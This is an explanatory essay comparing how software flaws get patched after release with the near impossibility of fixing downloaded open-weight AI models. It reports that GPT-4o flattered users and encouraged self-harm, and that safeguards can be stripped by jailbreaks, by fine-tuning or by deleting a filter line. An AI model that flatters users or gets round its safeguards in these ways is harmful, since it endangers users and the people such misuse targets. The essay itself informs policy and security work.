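# Open model weights and the software update model: what can be fixed after release

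## Patches, model weights and the argument for fixing problems later

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, the learned numbers that make it work, and so have a complete working copy. Makers of ordinary software also distribute copies, and for decades they have shipped them with security flaws and fixed the flaws afterwards. Some people conclude that AI developers can do the same. Whether they can depends on what a fix involves and who holds the copy that needs fixing.

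### How a software repair works

An exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw to attack a system. For example, a photo viewer may read an image's size from the start of the file and set aside that much memory before loading the picture. If the programmer forgot to check the stated size against the actual data, a file that declares a small size but contains more data will overwrite neighbouring memory, which may hold the addresses of the instructions the computer will run next. Most people will never notice this flaw, apart from an occasional crash. But an attacker who learns of it can build an exploit by making an image whose extra data redirects the computer to the attacker's own instructions, and can then email it to strangers.

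The maker's remedy is a patch, a change sent out to repair software already in use. Here it might be two lines of code that compare the declared size with the real one and reject the file if they differ. The name comes from the time when suppliers sent patches on punched cards or paper tape, and customers cut out the faulty section and put in the replacement. Automatic updates over the internet reached personal computers with Mac OS 9 and Windows ME. Today the viewer, or the operating system under it, periodically contacts the maker's server, downloads any newer version, checks a digital signature to confirm where it came from, and replaces the old files. The rigged picture then does nothing on that machine, though it still works on every machine without the update.

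The customer holds a copy of the software, but the maker can still send patches for it. The customer has good reason to install them, because the attacks they prevent would hit the customer's own computer.

### Weights, hosted models and fine-tuning

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers in those calculations. Developers arrive at the weights by training the model on numerous examples, as NTIA (the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency) explains, rather than writing them by hand. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) put the usual size of the resulting file below 256 gigabytes. The largest models have outgrown that since, but copying one is still an ordinary file transfer. To run the model, a person also needs its architecture (the code that specifies its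 structure) and inference code, which feeds inputs through the weights. A competent programmer can write their own inference code instead of using the developer's.

Developers choose how much of this to release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, presents the options as a range. The first edition (2025) matched them with familiar kinds of software. The table below combines the two.

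| Access | What outsiders can do | Example | Comparable software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) | A hedge fund's private trading algorithm |
| Hosted | Use the model through an app or programming interface | Midjourney, Claude 4 | Consumer software in the cloud |
| Open-weight | Download the model and run it themselves | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | Proprietary desktop software |
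| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also run the training code, within the licence | BLOOM | Source-available software |
| Fully open | Use, change and share everything | GPT-NeoX | Open-source software |

For repair, the most important distinction is between the second row and the third. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users send text and get text back without access to the weights. From the third row down, any user can be a holder, meaning a person or organisation with its own copy of the weights. The other distinctions matter for other purposes. For instance, people often call open-weight models "open source", though most developers keep back the training data and code, and some attach conditions. Meta's licence for LLaMA-2 barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. But a holder can still run and alter the model, even in ways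 the licence forbids.

Like desktop software, an open-weight model can run on machines its developer doesn't control. The comparison is somewhat misleading, though, because a desktop program usually includes an updater that contacts its maker, and a file of weights is only numbers, with no updater.

In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an updated version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could do this because it hosts GPT-4o on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot roll back the downloaded copies.

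People who hold a model's weights can change their own copies as they please, mainly by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Someone might fine-tune a general model to take medical notes, or to write in a language that its developer neglected. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, while fine-tuning is much cheaper because it needs far less computing power and skill. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a graduate-level course in machine learning would be enough preparation, though experience helps when the training goes wrong.

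According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes enough expertise that well-resourced actors account for most of the risk of misuse. But once one of these actors has made a harmful version, anyone can pass it on.

### Where safeguards sit

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards, called trained refusals, are in the weights. The developer trains the model on requests it should decline until it also declines similar ones. Other safeguards are outside the model. The provider can filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of abuse, and ban abusers. The leading developers of hosted models use both kinds.

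These safeguards can fail even when combined. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get past the refusals, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a programming interface, which gives attackers another way to bypass the safeguards. But the provider can inspect the training examples customers submit, and can change the filters the day after an attack.

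Publishing a model's weights makes the safeguards around it optional. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* reports that users could remove the unsafe-content filter from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, by deleting a single line of the inference code. Monitoring and bans no longer work, since a person running a model at home has no account. Refusals trained into the model remain in the published weights, but users can remove them by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

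### The retrofit-later argument

This leaves open whether a developer should publish model weights. Software was also released with serious defects, and few people now wish that the internet had been delayed. The argument from that history has the following steps.

1. The internet and the software on it shipped insecure.
2. People found the flaws in use, often because somebody had attacked through them.
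3. Makers repaired the flaws, and became better at repairing them.
4. The benefits of releasing early exceeded the harm done along the way.
5. So developers can release AI, open weights included, and secure it in the same way.

Martin Casado, a networking researcher turned investor at Andreessen Horowitz, made the case for fixing problems later in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Casado recalled the Morris worm, which spread by copying itself across the early internet, and the alarm when attacks reached hospitals that had just gone online. Policymakers nonetheless kept the technology open and regulated its uses. Casado asked of AI, "why don't we use the same method that we did before?"

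Few people dispute the first premise. Paul Mockapetris invented the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. In Cloudflare's *If I Knew Then What I Know Now* (2017), he said that the original design had no security at all, and that a system good for ten years had by then been in use for thirty.

Two computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, give the fullest recent statement of the second and third premises in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that worms caused billions of dollars in damage, but access to computers was not restricted. Instead, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and got better at patching. A closer parallel to AI, they add, is fuzzers, programs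 that search for flaws by bombarding software with odd inputs and have long outdone any human at the task. Anyone, including attackers, could download fuzzers, but they became mainly a tool of defence, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems under test.

The fourth premise has weaker support. R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* credits American dominance in digital technology to the "permissionless innovation" of the 1990s, meaning freedom to launch products without prior approval, and urges the same policy for AI. Casado likewise calls the decision to keep the internet open the main driver of growth over the last 20 years. Neither estimates the harm to compare it with the gain. Kapoor and Narayanan, who share the general outlook, concede that attackers had the advantage for a time, that fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that government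 action might plausibly have prevented some of the damage. Even if the internet's benefits outweighed its harms, more security at the start might have reduced those harms.

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, objected to extending the argument to AI because developers train models instead of engineering them and often do not know at release what a model can do. Casado replied that nobody could predict the internet either, which seems a fair answer about surprise. (His further claim that AI had produced no comparable harm and the threats were theoretical has held up less well. Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks.) But the internet's surprises were bearable because people could act on them afterwards. The argument therefore relies on a premise missing from its list, that somebody can change the copies already in use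 soon enough to matter.

The maker of a photo viewer can patch copies already in use, although even willing owners are often slow to install a patch. The provider of a hosted model can also fix it after release. The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies that others have downloaded, and advocates of openness acknowledge this. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote, calls the release of weights irreversible. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open weights, grants that released weights are beyond the developer's control.

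They can hold both views largely because the repairs they have in mind are to something other than the model. Administrators dealt with the Morris worm by patching the computers it could infect, not the worm itself. On this reading, an open-weight model is like the worm, or the fuzzer, and the security work falls on the hospitals, power grids and small agencies that somebody might attack with its help. This is a better argument than the claim that developers will fix their models later, and people who cite internet history do not always distinguish the two. But it also depends on copies being updated, in this case copies of the defenders' software. Somebody still has to update the hospital's software before the attack, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves count hospitals among the places that lack the capacity to defend themselves.

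### Who wants the flaw fixed

The photo viewer's owner wanted the patch. That was easy to take for granted, and with models it often fails to hold.

A user-harming flaw is one that hurts the person running the model, such as GPT-4o's flattery and encouragement of self-harm. If OpenAI had released that version with open weights, it could not have withdrawn the copies, but it could have posted a corrected file and explained why. Most holders who heard the news would have had reason to switch. Some would not have heard, since, as *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) points out, even well-intentioned users do not all keep up with changes after a release. Still, the holder and the developer both want the flaw fixed, as they do with ordinary patches.

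A third-party-harming flaw is a capability or missing safeguard that lets someone who has the weights hurt other people. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The model already does what the people making this material want, and a corrected version would serve them worse, so announcing a fix will not persuade them to install it.

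*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* makes nearly the same distinction, between malicious use and the spread of unresolved flaws. But which category a problem falls into depends as much on who has the model as on the defect. Suppose an open-weight model will write convincing messages to trick people out of their passwords, and its developer publishes a new version that refuses. A bank that runs its customer service on the model will probably install the new version, because it does not want its chatbot producing such messages, but a fraudster who has the old version will keep using it.

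## How software is repaired after release, and how long it takes

Owners of ordinary software nearly always want its flaws fixed, yet many take weeks or months to install a patch, and some never do.

A repair has five steps: someone finds the flaw, the maker writes a fix, the fix reaches the machines that need it, the owners install it, and the old version goes out of use. The steps depend on different people with different reasons to act.

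### Finding the flaw and writing the fix

OpenSSL is a free library of code that many web servers use to encrypt their connections. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a new feature, Heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. But the code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few bytes, state a length of 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or the server's private encryption key. The fix, as with the photo viewer, was to add that check.

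This flaw, Heartbleed, went unreported for two years. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues recount in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that a Google security employee found it on March 21, 2014, and that Google patched its own servers the same day. Google told OpenSSL's developers on April 1. The security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently on April 2.

Software makers look for flaws to protect their reputations, large users such as Google to protect their own servers, and independent researchers for bounties or recognition. Criminals and intelligence agencies look too. If they find a flaw first, they can attack before anyone has started on a fix, which is called a zero-day attack. Defenders seem to have found Heartbleed first. Durumeric and colleagues searched traffic recordings from four sites and found no attacks before OpenSSL's developers announced the flaw and released the fix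 on April 7. Attempts began within 24 hours of the announcement and eventually came from almost 700 sources.

A program's maker writes the fix, usually quickly. In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues studied 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs, including browsers, Adobe Reader and Microsoft Word. For 77% of the flaws, patched versions began to appear on users' machines within a week before or after the flaw was publicly disclosed.

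A fix released in haste can introduce new faults. An earlier serious flaw in OpenSSL, announced in July 2002, let attackers take over a web server, and the developers published a repaired version within about an hour. *Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003) reports that this version also contained new safety checks that shut the program down when they failed, so anyone could now crash a server by sending it bad data. The developers released a second version on August 8, which had build problems, and a third the next day. Four weeks after the original announcement, fewer than 5% of the servers in Rescorla's sample ran the third version. Administrators who had updated once generally did not update again.

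A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the check that the maker added and work out what input would have failed it. This is a particular problem when two programs share faulty code and one is patched first. Nappa and colleagues found 80 such flaws, for which the two programs' patches came out a median of 11 days and a maximum of 118 days apart. In one case from 2011, patching of Adobe Reader started six days after patching of Flash for the same flaw, which gave attackers time to learn from the Flash patch how to attack Reader.

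### Getting the fix to the machine

In 1988 there was hardly any system for delivering software fixes. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) reports that Robert Morris released his worm at 6 p.m. on November 2 and that the first public warning came at 12:34 the next morning. Programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere worked out corrections overnight and sent them to mailing lists and discussion groups. Each administrator then had to read the message, change or replace the affected programs by hand, and restart them. Many sites had disconnected from the network to keep the worm out, so they could not receive the corrections over it.

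By 2001 a software maker could put a patch on its website for anyone to download, but owners still had to know that they needed it. On June 26 that year, Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in its web server software that a security firm had disclosed eight days earlier. Twenty-three days after the patch came out, on July 19, the Code Red worm used that flaw to infect more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours.

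Moore and colleagues found that most of the infected machines whose type they could identify were on home and small-business connections. The number of active infections also rose at around eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, although companies don't usually switch off their web servers at night. The researchers suspect that many of the machines were office desktops whose users didn't know a web server was running and so had no reason to look for a patch for it.

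The Slammer worm of January 2003 allowed even less time to react. It attacked Microsoft's database software through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Nobody could have installed the patch in that time, so only machines that already had it were safe.

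In October 2003, Microsoft began releasing its security patches on a fixed day, the second Tuesday of each month. Large companies wanted a predictable schedule because they run complicated systems and have to plan their patching. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009) point out in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* that the schedule mainly helped those companies, which were already better protected than most home users, while a finished browser patch might wait weeks for the next release date. Microsoft did make exceptions. In December 2008 it released an emergency patch for Internet Explorer after attackers had reportedly used a flaw to infect more than two million computers.

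With automatic updates, users no longer had to look for patches, but most programs still needed the user's permission to install them. Google's Chrome browser, first released in 2008, checked for a new version every five hours, downloaded and installed it in the background without requiring permission, and switched to it the next time the user restarted the browser. Users could not turn this off.

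Duebendorfer and Frei compared Chrome with three other browsers. Duebendorfer worked at Google, which makes Chrome. A browser sends its version number whenever it requests a web page, so they used the logs of Google's web servers to count how many active users had each new release over the following three weeks. The table below gives the best result for each browser. The last column, from Nappa and colleagues, gives a different measure, which is the time it took for half of the machines with a vulnerable version to get a patched one.

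| Browser | How users got an update in 2009 | Active users on the newest version after 21 days | Median days until half of vulnerable machines had the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Installed silently | 97% | 15 |
| Firefox | Downloaded automatically, installed with one click | 85% | 36 |
| Safari | Offered through Apple's software updater | 53% | 123 |
| Opera | Downloaded and reinstalled by hand | 24% | 228 |

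The browsers ranked in the same order on both measures, and updates spread faster when they required less of the user. Updating Opera typically involved about ten decisions, such as where to install the program and whether to accept the licence.

The two studies report different update speeds for Chrome, mainly because they counted different things. Duebendorfer and Frei found 97% of users on the newest version after three weeks, while Nappa and colleagues found that it took 246 days to patch 90% of vulnerable machines. Duebendorfer and Frei relied on requests that browsers sent to Google, so they missed browsers that nobody opened. Nappa and colleagues used five years of records of the files on 8.4 million Windows machines with Symantec security software, which include programs that people had installed and forgotten. They could not tell when someone had uninstalled a program, so their figures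 may somewhat overstate how many vulnerable copies remained.

### Getting it installed

Once a patch is available, the owner decides whether and when to install it. The owner has more reason than anyone to do so, but also has some reasonable excuses for waiting. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) explains that an administrator who patches too soon may install a faulty patch that makes the system unstable, while one who patches too late may be attacked. Some home users wrote to Duebendorfer and Frei that updates interrupted their work, broke things, or changed an interface they liked.

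Rescorla expected the administrators of OpenSSL servers to be better than most at patching. They had chosen to run security software, were probably more experienced than average, and faced a flaw that could let an attacker take over the whole server. Rescorla found 891 such servers through a search engine and tested them regularly with a message one byte too long. A patched server rejected the message, while an unpatched one accepted it without harm.

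Administrators had fixed 23% of the servers a week after the announcement, and less than a third after two weeks. Patching then nearly stopped. When a worm called Slapper began to exploit the flaw on September 13, more than six weeks after the fix came out, almost 60% of the servers were still vulnerable. The worm prompted a second round of patching, which levelled off with about a third still vulnerable. Rescorla concluded that administrators fell into three groups of roughly equal size: some patched on hearing of the flaw, some waited for an actual attack, and some did nothing.

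Code Red had produced a similar pattern a year earlier. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day from late July 2001. The news was full of predictions that the worm would return on August 1, but the number of patched machines rose only about 1.5% a day. After the worm returned, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%. By mid-August it was 66% in Britain and 13% in China, a gap Moore and colleagues blamed on poor communication with non-English-speaking countries.

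As a stopgap in 2002, administrators could block the OpenSSL attack completely by changing one setting to turn off an outdated version of the encryption protocol that hardly anyone needed. They appeared to have done this on at most ten of the servers in Rescorla's sample. Most vendors' notices had not mentioned that it would work.

Professional management helped much more. Four weeks after the 2002 announcement, 71% of the servers in groups of one to four were still vulnerable, compared with 15% of those at Verio, a large hosting company. Verio could fix many customers' servers together, and did so over two days in August. But when one company manages many servers, its delay can leave them all vulnerable. Alabanza, another hosting company, fixed none of its servers until the worm arrived.

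The response to Heartbleed in 2014 was faster, at least among the most popular sites. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites in the top million were vulnerable at the start. All of the top 100 had the fix within 48 hours. Across the top million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, and 3.1% eight weeks later. Most of the improvement came in the first two weeks.

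Three weeks in, Durumeric and colleagues began writing to the operators of about 150,000 servers that were still vulnerable. They contacted one group first so they could compare it with the group not yet contacted. Patching was 47% higher among operators who had received a message. So even after worldwide publicity, some operators had left their servers unpatched because nobody had told them directly.

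A patch stops new attacks, but it can't recover what an attacker has already taken. If someone had used Heartbleed to steal a site's private key, they could still impersonate the site after it was patched. The site also needed a new key and a new certificate, the digital document that proves its identity. Among the popular sites still vulnerable on April 9, 73% installed the patch within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of the sites that did replace them, 14% reused the old key, so the new certificate didn't protect them if that key had been stolen.

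### Retiring the old version

A software maker saves work when everyone upgrades to its newest version, because it no longer has to test and repair the others. Users may see less benefit in upgrading. Other programs may depend on the old version, and the new one can require a newer operating system. After Apple limited the Safari updates of late 2008 to recent versions of its operating system, the share of Safari users running the newest release three weeks after it came out fell from 53% to 33%.

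Owners who have fallen behind on updates also tend to stay behind. In Rescorla's sample, administrators fixed 70% of the servers running the newest version of OpenSSL when the flaw became known, and none of those running the oldest. When makers stop writing patches for an old version, the machines that still run it remain exposed to every flaw found afterwards. Some devices, such as cheap cameras, have no practical way to receive updates.

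Sometimes the owner doesn't know that an old version is installed. For example, a printer's installation disc may add an outdated copy of Adobe Reader, for reading the manual, to a computer that already has the current one. Nappa and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this. On a test machine with both versions, they used a harmless-looking browser add-on to copy part of the old program over the new one, then broke in through a flaw that the owner would have thought was fixed.

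### How long the average machine stays exposed

A simple formula can summarise the last steps of a repair. Suppose that some share of machines, *r*, never gets the patch, and that among the rest the number without it halves every *h* days. The share still unpatched *t* days after the patch comes out is then

r + (1 − r) × 2^(−t/h)

As an illustration, take a half-life *h* of 14 days and let 5% of machines never get the patch. After two weeks about 53% are unpatched, after four weeks 29%, and after two months 10%. Adding up these shares over a year gives the number of days for which an average machine is exposed. For a period much longer than the half-life, the total over *T* days is very nearly

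r × T + (1 − r) × h / ln 2

Here the first part is 0.05 × 365, or about 18 days, and the second is 0.95 × 14 / 0.693, or about 19 days. The average machine is exposed for about 37 days in the first year, compared with 365 without a patch. Even this slow and incomplete repair removes about nine-tenths of the exposure, which is the best argument for releasing software and fixing it later.

In this example, the few machines that never get the patch account for almost half of the total. Cutting the half-life to seven days would lower the average to 28 days, and halving the share of machines that are never patched would lower it to 29. With the 45-day half-life that Nappa and colleagues found across the ten programs they studied, the average would be about 80 days.

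Rescorla fitted a curve of the same shape to the OpenSSL servers. Before the worm, the half-life was only about six days because the owners who were going to patch did so quickly, but the curve flattened with 60% of servers still unpatched. If it had stayed there for a year, the average server would have been exposed for about 220 days. Delivering patches faster to willing owners would do little to reduce that average.

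The formula starts counting when the patch comes out, so it ignores zero-day attacks. It also treats all days of exposure as equally dangerous, although attackers often strike early. Nappa and colleagues could date the first known exploit for 54 flaws. In the median case, at most 14% of vulnerable machines had the patch when that exploit appeared.

More recent figures suggest that attackers have sped up more than owners have. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time from a patch to the first exploitation had fallen from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days for flaws disclosed in 2023. In the illustration, 79% of machines are still unpatched on the fifth day. Equipment that connects an organisation's network to the internet is especially urgent to patch, but Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations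 had fully fixed only about 54% of the exploited flaws it tracked in such equipment, taking a median of 32 days.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, attackers exploited two critical flaws in the programming language PHP before a patch was available. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. About 70% of websites use PHP, and researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

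Researchers and software makers normally keep such a flaw secret until the patch is ready, so that owners and attackers learn of it at the same time. This time, news of the flaws leaked early. PHP's developers scheduled their fixes for 14:00 UTC on October 21, but *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before then.

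Website owners had few good options while they waited. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) lists some of the advice in circulation, including two unofficial changes to server settings that might lower the risk for a few hours. When someone suggested that turning off one feature might be enough, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP". Some organisations, including the BBC and Wikipedia's operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, restricted access to their sites instead, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

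The fixes for PHP 8.2 to 8.5 came out on schedule, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) says they set off mass patching worldwide. The flaws reportedly went back as far as PHP 5, which dates from 2004, and *PHP2Shell* (Digital Matters, 2026) says sites on version 8.1 and older were the hardest to fix. Their owners could not just install the small update, and might first have to make years-old code work with a newer version.

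By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). That is a much better result than Code Red's, despite the leak, but it took an emergency effort by a great many people. Also on October 26, Fadilpašić's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (2026) reported a further flaw that could let attackers run code and would not get an emergency patch.

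AI can help anyone with access to a capable model find flaws faster, and perhaps write fixes faster. It helps less with website owners' part of the repair, since they still have to test updates and some haven't maintained their sites for years. If AI audits find serious flaws more often, owners will have to go through these slowest steps more often, and with less warning.

### What EU law will require

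For most of this history, manufacturers decided for themselves how long to support a product and whether to patch it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to support and patch the software and connected devices they sell in the EU.

Under the act, a manufacturer must deal with flaws throughout a support period, which must last at least five years unless people can be expected to use the product for less time. The manufacturer must tell buyers the month and year support ends. Security updates must normally be free and come without delay, and each one must stay available for at least ten years or until the support period ends, whichever is later. Where it makes sense for the product, updates must install automatically by default, but users must be able to opt out or postpone them.

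These duties apply from December 11, 2027, and generally only to products that go on sale, or that the manufacturer substantially changes, from that date. The reporting rules apply from September 11, 2026, and also cover older products. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Software developed and shared non-commercially is exempt, and organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties.

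The act should help most with products whose makers would otherwise have abandoned them, and automatic installation should reach owners who never think about updates. But the act doesn't require owners to accept a patch or stop using an old version, so an owner who turns updates off can keep running the flawed program for as long as the machine works.

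## Trying the same repair steps on released weights

Every copy of an open-weight model starts out like a program whose owner has turned updates off. The table below compares the five repair steps for ordinary software, a hosted model and published weights.

| Step | Ordinary software | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Makers, researchers and attackers all look | The provider can watch how people use the model, while outsiders test it through the interface | Anyone can test the weights, but the developer can't see how holders use them |
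| Writing the fix | Often a few lines of code | New training, a new filter, new instructions or a return to an older version | Usually new training, which produces a new file |
| Delivering it | The maker's update system | The provider changes its own servers | The developer posts the new file and announces it |
| Installing it | The owner accepts the update | Users have nothing to install | Each holder must download, test and switch |
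| Retiring the old version | The maker ends support, but copies still run | The provider shuts it down | Copies still run, and holders can share them |

### When the provider keeps the weights

When one company hosts every copy of a model, it can repair them all quickly. On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company monitored early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and didn't require ChatGPT's users to do anything.

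OpenAI had gone back to an older version rather than repairing the faulty one, and it was still working out what had gone wrong when it published its account on May 2.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 that Friday afternoon and that Anthropic disabled both models for all users late that day, since it had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order.

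The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, and Anthropic did not think the finding justified a withdrawal. The company still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the reported technique. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old classifier did. Fable 5 came back on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

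Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, also produced the demonstration. If the government had been equally worried about Kimi K2.7, it could not have ordered anyone to switch off the copies people had already downloaded.

A provider has this control only while nobody else has the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Some protections, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would take years to put in place. Stolen weights would be as hard to recall as published ones, and the thieves would not have a legitimate developer's reputation or legal position to protect.

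### Finding the flaw

Publishing the weights helps with this step because outsiders can run as many tests as they like, examine the model's inner workings, and retrain it to see what it can be made to do. Bengio and colleagues think this makes someone more likely to find harmful flaws, though it doesn't guarantee it.

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published a language model called WizardLM-2 without the safety testing that the company requires. OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for customers, then tested the toxicity of the model's output and published the results. Outsiders also found the worst problem with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator from 2022. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that its training data included hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. They could check the data because it was public, but most open-weight developers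 don't publish theirs.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery partly by watching usage for two days. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that attacks are also difficult to trace to a particular open-weight model. If a model misbehaves only in certain long, private conversations, its developer may not find out until someone with a copy complains.

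Attackers can study the weights too. According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers may also be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

### Making a corrected version

The programmer fixed the photo viewer by adding two lines of code. A model has no equivalent lines, so the developer usually has to change the training and rerun part of it.

For GPT-4o, OpenAI says developers take a model that has finished its main training and train it further on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

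OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

A corrected model can have new faults. Software patches can introduce them too, as OpenSSL's did in 2002, but other programmers can read the changed lines. Nobody can read the changes in a retrained model's weights and tell what they will do. Since retraining to fix one behaviour may alter others, the developer has to test the whole model again.

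Fixing some flaws requires a new model. Stability AI, which paid for the training of Stable Diffusion 1.5, told IEEE Spectrum (*Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?*, 2024) that it had used filtered training data for later versions. People who switched to those versions got better safeguards. But in August 2024, version 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, with over six million downloads in a month.

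The quickest repairs to the hosted models did not change the weights. OpenAI changed its instructions to GPT-4o, and Anthropic added a classifier in front of Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can publish new instructions or a new classifier too, but everyone who has a copy of the weights decides whether to use them.

Fine-tuned versions need repairs of their own. If a hospital has fine-tuned an open-weight model to take medical notes and the developer then corrects the original, the hospital must fine-tune the corrected model and repeat its own tests to benefit. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) looked for descendants of 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and found that only 136 had derivatives on Hugging Face, 419 in total. Most flawed models therefore don't spread far through derivatives, but popular ones do. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, offered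 hundreds of derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Reaching the copies

Once the corrected file is ready, the developer can post it, put a warning on the old version's page, and announce the change, but none of these steps changes the copies people have already downloaded.

Many people use an open-weight model through a hosting company that runs it on its own servers, and the company can switch all its customers to a new version at once. DeepInfra has replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a newer image generator and redirects customers' requests to it, according to its page *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5*. DeepInfra gives low usage as the reason, but a host could do the same for safety. A customer who prefers the old model can still look for another host or download the model.

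The programs that run models get updates, although owners may ignore them. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked Ollama servers reachable from the open internet between February 2025 and February 2026. From October 2025, a 2024 release that predates the fix for a known flaw, Probllama, was among the three most common versions every month. People who leave a server exposed are probably worse than average at updating. But they can check their version number and install an updated program, while someone with a file of weights can't learn from the file that a newer version exists.

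### Holders who want the fix

Even when a flaw harms users and holders of the weights want it fixed, they may wait before switching to the corrected version. A company that has built a product on a model has adjusted its prompts to it, checked its answers and worked out the running costs, and may have to redo this work for a new version.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests this is a reason people keep using old versions. It measured requests to hosted open-weight models and found that V3.1 and V3.2, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had not fully displaced the older V3 and R1. The data are a snapshot, so they do not show how fast users were switching to the newer versions.

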